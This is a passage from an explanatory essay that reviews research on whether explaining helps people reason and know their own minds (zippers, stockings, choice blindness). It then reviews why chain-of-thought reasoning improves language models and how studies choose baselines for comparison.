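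That is a large difference, but it comes from only 21 students, so the true effect could be anything from slight to enormous. The cause is also unclear. Describing the rules may have interfered with knowledge the students couldn't put into words, or they may have made up false rules and followed them, much like the people who kept sorting vehicles by an unreliable clue.

The evidence on looking for rules during learning is mixed. Several later experiments, including one that Dulany and colleagues published in 1984, found no disadvantage. In 1980, Reber and colleagues found that looking for rules could help if they arranged the strings to make the structure easy to see. So the search itself probably isn't harmful, but it seems to be a poor use of time when people have little chance of finding the right rule.

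### Does thinking harder lead to worse choices?

People may also find it hard to say why they like something. In 1991, Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Some wrote down their reasons before rating. Students who gave no reasons agreed quite well with the experts at the product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports*, while those who gave reasons hardly agreed with them. The ratings of students who gave reasons did match those reasons, so they may have relied on whatever qualities were easiest to name. But agreeing with experts is a questionable standard for taste, since a student who prefers the experts' least favourite jam isn't making a mistake.

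In 2004, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued more broadly that in complicated decisions, unconscious thought can weigh many facts better than deliberate thought, which can attend to only a few at a time. He gave people a long list of facts about four apartments, arranged so that one apartment was better than the others. Some people chose at once, some thought for a few minutes, and some spent those minutes on a distracting task. The distracted people tended to make the best choices.

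Dozens of experiments followed, with conflicting results. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people under the conditions that earlier research had suggested were most favourable to the effect, and found no advantage for distracted people. In a meta-analysis of the earlier experiments, they found the advantage only in studies with small samples. One would expect this if there were no effect and journals mostly published the small studies that happened to find one, because chance produces large differences more often in small samples.

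The failure of this claim doesn't mean that deliberating always helps. If distracted people choose as well as people who deliberate, the extra thought may have been wasted. The result also doesn't count against verbal overshadowing, because Dijksterhuis didn't ask people to put anything into words. People can think about apartments in pictures or feelings, and the distracting task was meant to stop every kind of conscious thought.

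### How strong is the evidence for each effect?

From strongest to weakest, the claims rank roughly as follows:

| Claim | Main evidence | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a face 20 minutes after seeing it, just before a lineup, makes people worse at recognising it | 22 laboratories, all with results in the same direction | Very well |
| Describing a face at once makes people slightly worse at recognising it 20 minutes later | 31 laboratories combined | Fairly well, but the effect is small |
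| People judge tilted glasses better by imagining the movement than by reasoning | Schwartz and Black's experiments | Plausible, but not a direct test of harm from words |
| Talking makes people worse at spatial problems | Gilhooly and colleagues' 80 students | Uncertain, and probably a small effect |
| Looking for the rules of an artificial grammar, or describing them, makes people worse at applying them | Reber's experiments and Fallshore and Schooler's 21 students | Mixed for looking, barely tested for describing |
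| Talking harms insight more than step-by-step thinking | Schooler and colleagues' experiments | Poorly, with several failures to find it |
| Deliberating makes complex choices worse than distraction does | Small studies with conflicting results | Very poorly |

The order in the middle is debatable. One could rank the spatial problems above the tilted glasses, because Gilhooly and colleagues tested talking itself, but their result was only just significant, and some individual problems showed the opposite effect. A larger experiment could move the grammar result a long way in either direction. In 2010, someone might reasonably have ranked the claims about faces and complex choices together, since both rested on striking early results and a mixed set of mostly small studies. Large replications later confirmed the effect for faces but found no sign of the one for complex choices.

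## Do people know how well they understand, and why they answered as they did?

The good students in the 1989 physics study noticed far more often than the poor ones that they had not understood something. Most people overlook such failures, at least with everyday objects. Psychologists have also found that people can give confident reasons for a choice that had other causes. Knowing how well one understands something and knowing why one gave an answer are separate abilities. A shopper might know exactly how a zipper works and still be wrong about why she prefers one coat.

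### Rating a zipper twice

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they named the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate how well they understand how something works, and they do so less when they try to explain it.

Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with sample explanations of a crossbow that showed shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*). After each explanation, they rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that experts considered central to the device, and another after reading an expert's explanation (Ylikoski, 2009, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*). In these later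 ratings, they judged how much they had known at the start. The ratings fell at each step, and many participants were shocked by their own ignorance.

Most people can say that a zipper's slider pushes two rows of teeth together, but explaining why the teeth stay together is harder. Each tooth has a small bump on one side and a hollow on the other. The slider brings the rows together at an angle so that each bump can enter the hollow of the next tooth, and once the rows are parallel, the teeth hold each other in place. Someone can use zippers for decades without needing to know this. Keil (2010) reports in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people who try to explain a lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may give only one or two correct components.

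Other researchers later estimated the effect size from two of the 2002 experiments at 0.49, which is about medium. People have the illusion before they explain anything, and trying to explain reduces it. This is compatible with the finding that explaining did harm in the vehicle experiment, because people there had a rule that seemed to work, whereas people explaining a zipper often have nothing to write down.

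Rozenblit and Keil found much less overestimation, or none, when they asked about facts (such as the capitals of countries), procedures (such as how to cook pasta) and stories (such as the plots of films). General overconfidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, since overconfident people should overrate their knowledge of capitals too.

### Why people overestimate their understanding

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, summarised by Ylikoski, for why people overestimate how well they understand things. People may mistake what they can see in an object for something they know. You can work out how the pedals drive the wheel when a bicycle is in front of you, but you may not be able to from memory. People may also mistake one level of explanation for another. A driver who knows that the brakes stop the car may feel that she understands brakes, without knowing what the brake lines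 do. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, so people can't easily test themselves. And people rarely explain how devices work, so they have had few chances to find out that they can't.

The last two causes help explain the contrast with other kinds of knowledge. You can check whether you know the capital of Portugal by trying to recall it, and anyone who often cooks pasta gets regular evidence that they know how. Using a zipper provides no similar evidence of understanding, because it works whether or not its owner understands it.

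Later researchers have suggested that people also mistake other people's knowledge for their own. In experiments that Sloman and Rabb published in 2016, people claimed to understand a made-up phenomenon better if they read that scientists understood it and that the information was easily available. Keil thinks relying on what others know is usually sensible. Even scientists who use brain scanners often have only a modest grasp of how the signals become a picture, and trust colleagues who know more.

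Another proposed cause is that people overrate their understanding of things they feel they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor found support for this in 2021, but in their 2024 experiment, with 255 students in the analysis, the illusion was no larger for historical events that people thought it more desirable to understand. Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics, so education doesn't necessarily remove the illusion. None of the proposed causes is clearly better supported than the others.

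### Does explaining reveal specific gaps?

The usual interpretation is that people who try to explain a zipper discover what they don't know about zippers. If so, explaining a zipper should not affect how well they think they understand snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by having people rate six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. In the first two experiments, with 240 and 327 participants, all six were devices. The third, with 264 participants, had two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. In the second and third experiments, some people copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. These are the average ratings:

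| Experiment | What people did | What they rated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained one device | That device | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Explained one device | The other five | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Explained one device | That device | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Explained one device | The other five | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Copied a text | All six | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
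| 3 | Explained one topic | That topic | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Explained one topic | The other five | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Copied a text | All six | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Explaining one topic lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other topics at least as much as it lowered their rating for the topic they explained. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that ratings for the other topics fell more, because the pattern varied by item. But the usual interpretation predicts a clearly larger drop for the explained topic, and there was no sign of one.

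People who copied a text instead of explaining also lowered their ratings. Some of them may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. People's first answers to questions about themselves also tend to be higher than later ones, even when nothing happens in between. After the copyists' drop is subtracted, explaining lowered people's ratings of the explained topic by only 0.17 points on a seven-point scale in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. It lowered their ratings of the other topics by 0.25 and 0.27. Most earlier studies had no such comparison group, so part of the drop they reported may not have come from explaining.

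Repeated rating alone is unlikely to explain the drop in ratings. If second ratings always fell, they should also have fallen for procedures in the 2002 experiments, but they hardly did. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, doesn't explain the drop either. It moves high ratings down and low ratings up, so it would lower a group's average only if the researchers had picked the items that people rated highly.

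Participants may also have changed their minds about what the question meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker usually wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. If people first rate how well they can use a zipper and later rate how well they can explain it, their ratings will fall even if they still believe they know just as much. Meyers and colleagues tried to prevent this in the second and third experiments by telling everyone at the start that understanding meant being able to state how each step causes the next. Ratings still fell, but participants may not have fully seen how demanding that standard was until they tried to meet it.

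Meyers and colleagues suggest that people who fail to explain one thing start to doubt their knowledge in general. But in unpublished experiments, Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other topics by a similar amount. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so they would have had little failure to generalise from. Perhaps writing any detailed explanation shows people how much detail an explanation needs.

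There are other reasons for caution. In the third experiment, 119 people finished the explaining task and 145 the copying task, which suggests that more people gave up when they had to explain. Julianne Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, objects that Meyers and colleagues had participants re-rate everything on one page, which encourages them to compare the topics. Such comparisons might be why people who explained a speedometer in the third experiment then rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher, and of everything else lower. But when Wilson had people explain six devices and re-rate twelve, to her surprise she too found a larger drop for the ones they had not explained. In a second experiment, part of the drop remained a week later, even for devices new to the participants.

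Explaining may still reveal specific gaps. In earlier work, Wilson and Marsh found that the size of the drop depended partly on how complete people thought their explanation was and how many causal links it contained. But a lower rating doesn't by itself show that someone has found a particular gap, and it isn't necessarily more accurate. A student who feels less sure about everything still doesn't know what to study next, which may be one reason prompts about learners' own planning or performance did so little for learning.

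### From zippers to tax policy

People might hold less extreme opinions about public policies if they discovered that they understood them less well than they thought. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked Americans about policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After explaining in detail how a policy would bring about its effects, people said they understood it less well and became more moderate in their support or opposition. Explaining also made them less likely to donate to groups that campaigned on the issue. People who only listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not become more moderate. Listing reasons is easier, since someone can favour a flat tax because it seems fair without knowing how it would affect government revenue.

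The effect on opinions has not replicated well. *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records two failed replications of the study. In one, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) followed the original methods closely and found no significant effect on political moderation, although people did report understanding the policies less well after explaining them. Sloman, who had worked on the 2013 study, and Vives reported in 2022 that explaining moderated opinions on issues that people judge by their consequences, but not on issues that involve values they refuse to compromise on.

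So the effect on how well people think they understand a policy seems fairly dependable, but the effect on their opinion of it is doubtful. This is not too surprising, since a person can admit she doesn't know how a carbon market works and still be sure she wants lower emissions.

### Choosing between identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that the reasons people list for an opinion are often not why they hold it, though people usually assume they are. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed evidence that people can be unaware that something influenced them, and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their judgements.

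In their best-known example, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices. When the researchers asked the shoppers for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. Virtually everyone denied that position could have mattered when asked about it directly.

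If position had no influence, each pair should have attracted about 25 percent of the choices. The actual percentages imply that position changed the choice of at least a fifth of the shoppers, though this estimate is rough because there were only 52 of them. Some of those who denied any influence may therefore have been right, but they can't all have been, and those who were wrong seemed just as sure as the others.

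Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by working out a plausible cause. Shoppers know that fabric affects quality and that position doesn't, so they mention the fabric. On this account, people can be right about their reasons as long as the true cause is noticeable and plausible. The account also predicts that an outsider who hears about the situation will guess the reasons about as well as the person who made the choice.

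Nisbett and Bellows tested that prediction in an experiment published the same year. Students read about a job applicant, judged her on several qualities, and reported how much various details had affected each judgement. The researchers had varied these details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, to measure their real effects. Except when judging her intelligence, the students were poor at identifying what had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the guesses of other students who had only heard which details were involved.

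### What can people report?

In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also thought some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, they found clear evidence that students had some knowledge of what influenced them. They recommended asking when people have such knowledge, rather than whether they have it.

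Some of the original evidence was also hard to check. In one experiment, people tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking what they believed was a drug, but then didn't mention the pill as a reason. A reader of the blog post *the limits of introspection* points out in a comment that the 1966 paper on this experiment doesn't cover what people said about the pill. Nisbett and Wilson took that part from unpublished data, which they described only briefly.

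*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection should be expected to report in the stocking experiment. A shopper who handles the stockings from left to right might find that the last pair feels softest, and choose it for that reason. Her report would then be accurate but incomplete. She couldn't observe that the last pair felt softest because it was last. The researchers could detect the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, and she had made only one choice.

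Ericsson and Simon argued that people can usually report what they attend to while solving a problem, but have to guess when someone asks afterwards about causes that never crossed their minds. On this view, a person multiplying 24 by 36 can reliably report "one forty four" as a step and still be unable to say why she chose that method. Nisbett and Wilson's results are a good reason to doubt answers to "why" questions, but a weaker reason to doubt what people say while they work.

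### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In the stocking experiment, researchers could not tell which individual shoppers had given a wrong reason. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in its field, yet no research programme was continuing its experiments. They had recently developed a method to continue them, called choice blindness.

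In their first study, published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of these the experimenter used a magician's trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some named features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so those features can't have been the reason for their choice.

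The researchers compared these explanations with the ones people gave for faces they had actually chosen. The two kinds were similarly detailed, emotional and certain. A listener would have had trouble telling which were invented, and the speakers apparently couldn't tell either.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues found the same thing in a supermarket in 2010. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, and noticed no more than about a third of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained their preference while sampling the one they had rejected. In a 2013 study, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. A mistaken account of a past choice can therefore affect later choices.

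Choice blindness shows that people can invent a reason without noticing, but not that they usually do. The experimenter hands participants a photograph they didn't choose and presents it as their choice, which is strong false evidence that they can reasonably trust. The choices also mattered little to the participants, who may not have remembered the faces well. When people are given the photograph they did choose and mention a smile, they may well be remembering what attracted them. The similarity between true and false explanations shows only that nobody can tell them apart by how they sound.

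### What a fluent explanation shows

A fluent explanation from a person or a language model is much better evidence that the speaker understands the subject than that the stated reasons produced the answer. Someone who can say how the teeth of a zipper lock together knows at least part of how a zipper works, and a listener can check what they say. The feeling of understanding is weaker evidence that someone understands, because people have that feeling before they have tried to explain anything. Ylikoski suggests that the feeling works as a signal to stop looking for more information. It saves time when it is roughly right, but it can come too early.

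A speaker may have memorised even a good explanation. Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. By that standard, asking what would happen to the zipper if one tooth were missing, or if the slider were slightly too wide, is a better test than asking for an explanation. Someone who understands the mechanism can work out the answer, but someone who has only learned the explanation may not be able to.

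Questions like these don't help identify what caused an answer. A shopper could answer every follow-up question about the fabric sensibly and consistently and still have chosen the stockings because they were on the right. Her explanation shows what she noticed and what she considers a good reason for choosing them. To find out whether position affected the choice, researchers have to rearrange the stockings and ask more shoppers to choose.

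## Why does writing out its reasoning help a language model?

The shoppers in the stocking experiment gave their reasons after they had chosen, so the reasons couldn't have affected the choice. A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain can change the answer, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached it. It is less obvious why the chain should usually improve the answer.

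### The first chain-of-thought prompts

According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues had tried having models write intermediate results, which they called scratchpads, before chain-of-thought prompting was proposed. Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). When the prompt included eight sample problems with their reasoning, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

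Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that asking a model to think step by step works even without samples, and that samples with incorrect reasoning can help too. This suggests that the samples don't simply teach the model how to solve such problems. But extra length alone doesn't help. When Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write only a row of dots, about as long as the working would have been, it did no better than when it answered directly. The model seems to need to write something that it can use in the next step.

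### Using a result again

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer combines information from the tokens so far, computes on it, and passes the result to the next layer. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can do before it produces its next token, and this limit is the same for easy and hard questions.

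Writing out its reasoning lets the model get around this limit. The software adds each new token to the input, so a result from the top layer goes back in at the bottom, and every layer can build on it. Researchers call a calculation serial, as opposed to parallel, when it needs many steps in sequence.

Suppose a model has to say whether the string 101101 contains an even or odd number of 1s. It can keep a running count:

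| Digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

The model needs only the previous entry and the next digit to write each new entry. This calculation is tiny even if the string has a million digits. Without the written entries, the model has to compute the answer from the digits in one pass through its layers.

This example slightly overstates the need for written steps. A model could also count the 1s across all the digits at once and check whether the total is even. The numbers inside the model must be precise enough to represent the total, and longer strings require more precision. Li and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can't solve the problem for strings of every length, but they report that even one layer can be enough in practice.

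A better example is working out where five numbered cups end up after a long list of shuffles. The order of the shuffles matters, so counting doesn't help, and as far as anyone knows, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Without written steps, the models were right about 20 percent of the time, which is about what guessing among five cups would give. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle solved the problem even with few layers.

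Those models had also seen the intermediate arrangements during training, which might have taught them more about the task. To check this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same arrangements, but didn't feed the arrangements back in as input. These models, which couldn't build on their own results, still did badly on long lists.

Li and colleagues also prove that if a circuit of T simple logic gates can do a calculation, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in about T written steps. Each token records the output of one gate. To write the next token, the model looks up the two earlier outputs it needs and combines them.

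How much a model gains from writing out its reasoning depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the model gains very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens). If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can keep track of anything with a fixed number of possible states, such as the five cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

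These proofs concern what a transformer could do with ideal weights, and training may not find such weights. Some of them assume a slightly idealised design and rely on unproved but widely accepted conjectures about computation. The tennis-ball problem needs only two steps, and a large model has far more layers than that, so the limit on layers can't by itself explain why a chain of thought helps with easy arithmetic. Perhaps training seldom produces weights that let a model solve a whole word problem in one pass, even when such weights exist.

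### Joining facts that never appeared together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give another reason, based on the model's training data. They imagine asking a model trained on Wikipedia, "What is the climate of France's capital?" The article on France names Paris as the capital, and the article on Paris describes its climate, but an article on a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model that answers directly has to connect France with the climate of Paris, though the two seldom appeared together in training. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, each step connects things that often appeared together.

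Prystawski and colleagues call training data local when closely related things appear together and distantly related things don't. In the simplest case, A appears with B, and B appears with C, but A never appears with C. One can still work out the probability of C given A by going through the possible values of B:

P(C|A) = sum over B of P(C|B) × P(B|A)

This holds as long as knowing A makes no further difference to C once B is known. Suppose A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, and training has shown that

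- P(B=1|A=1) = 0.9
- P(C=1|B=1) = 0.9
- P(C=1|B=0) = 0.1

If A is 1, then B is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so

P(C=1|A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The model has never seen A with C, so if it answers directly, it may fall back on the base rate, which is how often C equals 1 overall. If B equals 1 half the time, the base rate is 0.5.

Approximating this sum takes many chains of thought. In each chain, the model writes one value for B, then gives C=1 a probability of 0.9 if it wrote B=1 and 0.1 otherwise. It writes B=1 in about nine chains out of ten, so the average approaches 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten chains for each estimate and found large errors when they used only a few.

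They tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. The training data came from ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1, some of which influenced others. Each sample listed the values of some of the variables. In every world, the researchers chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and never let both variables in a pair appear in the same sample. They then asked the models to predict one variable in a pair from the other, either directly or after writing values for variables in between.

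| Variables that appeared together in training | Did writing intermediate variables help? |
|---|---|
| Those close to one another in the network of influences | Yes, clearly |
| Almost all of them | Hardly |
| Groups that didn't match the network of influences | No |

In the first condition, the models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers chose the best ones. Irrelevant variables didn't help, much like the dots. For pairs that had appeared together in training, the direct predictions were already almost perfect, so a chain had nothing to add. In the third condition, the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, so the models had no reliable steps to combine. Their direct predictions were close to the base rate. Models trained on the right groups made direct predictions further from the base rate, so the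 0.5 in the example is an extreme case.

Local data also made training more efficient. A model trained on nearly all the variables together, including the test pairs, needed over three times as much training to answer as accurately as a model that was trained on small local groups and wrote out the steps. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why people learn from much less data than language models do, since people also encounter related things in small clusters. This is speculation, because they did not study people and real text is far messier than a list of ones and zeros.

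### Where the gains fall

If these mechanisms matter outside small experiments, a chain of thought should help most with questions that require many dependent steps or combine facts that seldom appear together. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a program), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the models averaged 56.8 percent with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

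Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same pattern. One dataset, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. As much as 95 percent of the gain from writing out reasoning on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues also looked at whether writing out reasoning helps more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. In one of their problems, Courtney says that there were 48 people, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20 percent. A model has to set up the equation (some number times 1.2 is 48) and then solve it (the number is 40). The researchers had models write the plan as a short computer program and then either give the answer at once or work through the program step by step. Having a plan accounted for little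 of the gain on many of the tasks. Working through the steps accounted for more, and having a computer run the program usually worked best. This fits the idea that written steps help a model carry out a long calculation.

There is less evidence for locality. StrategyQA, a dataset of questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", seems a good test because answering requires combining separate facts, such as when Aristotle lived and when laptops existed. A chain of thought helped 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA but made little difference on most datasets about common sense. Perhaps those questions rarely require combining separate facts, or large models have seen enough text that most of the relevant facts appeared together.

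These results describe models from 2024 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. The models were also only asked to answer directly, which doesn't stop them from reasoning first, although Sprague and colleagues checked that the answers usually came early in the response.

### What counts as a direct answer?

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 16 of 20 published comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct condition. To examine how much this matters, the researchers tested 36 models with a chain of thought, with requested answers and with forced answers. For requested answers, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without working. For forced answers, the researchers began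 the answer for the model and usually stopped it after at most 16 more tokens.

One problem was to divide 10 by 2/3. When asked for just the answer, one model wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When the researchers forced an answer, it wrote 10 × 3/2. This equals the correct answer, 15, but it counted as wrong because the scoring required a number.

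Twenty-nine of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had up to 35 billion weights. On GSM8K, these models went past 16 tokens in 43 percent of their requested answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 0 to 100 percent. Many long answers only restated the question, but 63 percent contained a step of reasoning, compared with at most 1 percent of the short ones. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

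Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, was the most accurate of the 36. Ariel and colleagues ran it with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. These are its results on 100 questions from each of four datasets. Gains are in percentage points and may differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded accuracies.

| Dataset | Requested | Forced | Chain of thought | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
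|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from given passages) | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.0% | 2.4 | 2.0 |

On a larger set of 398 MATH-500 questions, the chain of thought improved the model's accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. The first figure understates how much writing out its reasoning helps this model, because 79 percent of its requested answers were long, and all the long answers in a sample that Ariel and colleagues had checked contained reasoning. If long requested answers are about as accurate as chains of thought and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, a chain of thought would improve accuracy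 only on the remaining 21 percent. The expected gain over requested answers is then 16.0 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

Which models benefit most also depends on the baseline. When Ariel and colleagues switched baselines, the model that had gained more became the one that gained less in about one pair in five. Some published claims depend on the choice. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven of eight series of related models when compared with requested answers, but in only four of eight when compared with forced ones. The main finding of Sprague and colleagues held up well. On BIG-Bench Hard, writing out reasoning improved scores on symbolic tasks by 14.5 points more than on language tasks when compared with requested answers, and by 18.2 points more when compared with forced ones.

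*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the same problem. Models with their reasoning modes switched off still often wrote out reasoning, especially when they had to produce an answer themselves instead of choosing one. In one test, a Qwen model answered the same mathematics questions in three formats. It wrote only the answer 62.5 percent of the time when judging whether a proposed answer was right, 10.5 percent of the time when choosing from options, and never when it had to produce the answer itself.

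Lei and colleagues also wrote the start of each response for four models and scored the first answer the models gave. Average accuracy fell from 84 to 75 percent on yes-or-no questions, from 78 to 60 percent on multiple-choice questions, and from 84 to 33 percent on open-ended mathematics. A baseline that only asks a model to answer without reasoning therefore probably hides more of the benefit of written reasoning on open-ended mathematics than on multiple-choice questions.

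Forcing an answer doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of written reasoning either, as the 10 × 3/2 example shows. Beginning the model's reply can also help it for reasons unrelated to reasoning. On MATH-500, one Qwen model scored 50.7 percent when the researchers began its answer and 36.2 percent when they only asked for it, even though it almost never wrote long answers when asked.

### When is reasoning a help or a harm?

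A claim that reasoning helps or hurts a model is incomplete without a description of what the model did in the comparison condition. A near-zero difference between the two conditions is especially hard to interpret, because the reasoning may have had no effect or the model may have reasoned in both.

Comparing a model's accuracy when it is asked to reason with its accuracy when it is asked for only an answer can understate harm as well as benefit. Suppose writing out its reasoning lowers a model's accuracy on some task from 80 to 60 percent, and the model does so half the time, at random, even when asked for only an answer. Its accuracy when asked for only an answer will be 70 percent, so the harm will look like 10 points instead of 20. A second model with the same weakness that never reasons unless asked will show the full 20 points and wrongly seem more vulnerable.

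The right baseline depends on the question. A company that plans to ask a model for short answers needs to know how much a chain of thought would improve on the model's usual response to that request, including any reasoning it writes anyway. A researcher who wants to know what the written steps contribute should compare answers that follow those steps with forced answers, and check how many of the forced answers went wrong only because of their form. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, which makes the choice of baseline harder to avoid.

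Experiments on people have a milder version of this problem. The good students in the 1989 physics study explained a great deal without being required to, and some learners in any control group probably do the same silently. This would make prompts to explain look less useful than explaining is. Experimenters can give a control group another task, but they can't stop people's thinking the way they can stop a model's output after 16 tokens.

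### Do people's explanations work the same way?

Of the three accounts of why explaining helps people, gap filling is the closest to what happens in a model. A student who works out a line missing from a textbook and a model that goes from France to Paris to the climate of Paris both reach a conclusion their material never stated. But the model only combines facts it has already learned, while the physics students often had to go beyond what they could deduce, as the program Cascade did when it made up new rules. Cascade also kept those rules for later problems, whereas a model has to repeat the step about Paris in the next conversation.

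Neither mechanism resembles repairing a mental model. A chain of thought relies on the links in the model's weights, and writing them out doesn't correct the wrong ones, as was the case for the models trained on the wrong groups of variables. A model can detect a conflict in its own text, as GPT-4 did when it retracted its answer about 420 and 700, but that corrects only the current answer.

Pattern search doesn't have a clear counterpart either. People found the rule about the robots' feet by comparing cases and searching until they had a rule that covered them all. Written steps could help a model make such comparisons, but neither mechanism would make it favour a broad rule over a narrow rule with exceptions. If models overgeneralise when they reason, as people did with the vehicles, the cause must be something else, perhaps habits of explanation learned from human text.

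Serial computation isn't among the accounts of why self-explanation helps people, but people also work in steps. To multiply 24 by 36, they might work out 24 × 6 = 144 and remember it while they work out 24 × 30 = 720. Writing the results down helps because people can keep only a few in mind, but they can also take extra steps without saying or writing anything. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, participants who gave their reasons silently did as well as those who gave them aloud. An ordinary language model can take extra steps only by producing more tokens.

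## Do models learn from their own explanations?

A chain of thought has a lasting effect on a model only if someone trains the model on it. Developers now do this routinely, and the trained models get more new problems right. They may have learned more about the subject by explaining it, as students seem to, or they may have learned only to write better explanations. In the second case, most of the gain should disappear when the models have to answer without an explanation.

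### Training on solutions that worked

An early method for training a model on its own reasoning comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The training questions came with answers but no reasoning. The method repeats four steps:

1. Show the model ten sample questions with reasoning, then have it write reasoning and an answer for every training question.
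2. Discard the responses with wrong answers.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.
4. Use the trained model to write the next set of responses, and continue until accuracy stops improving.

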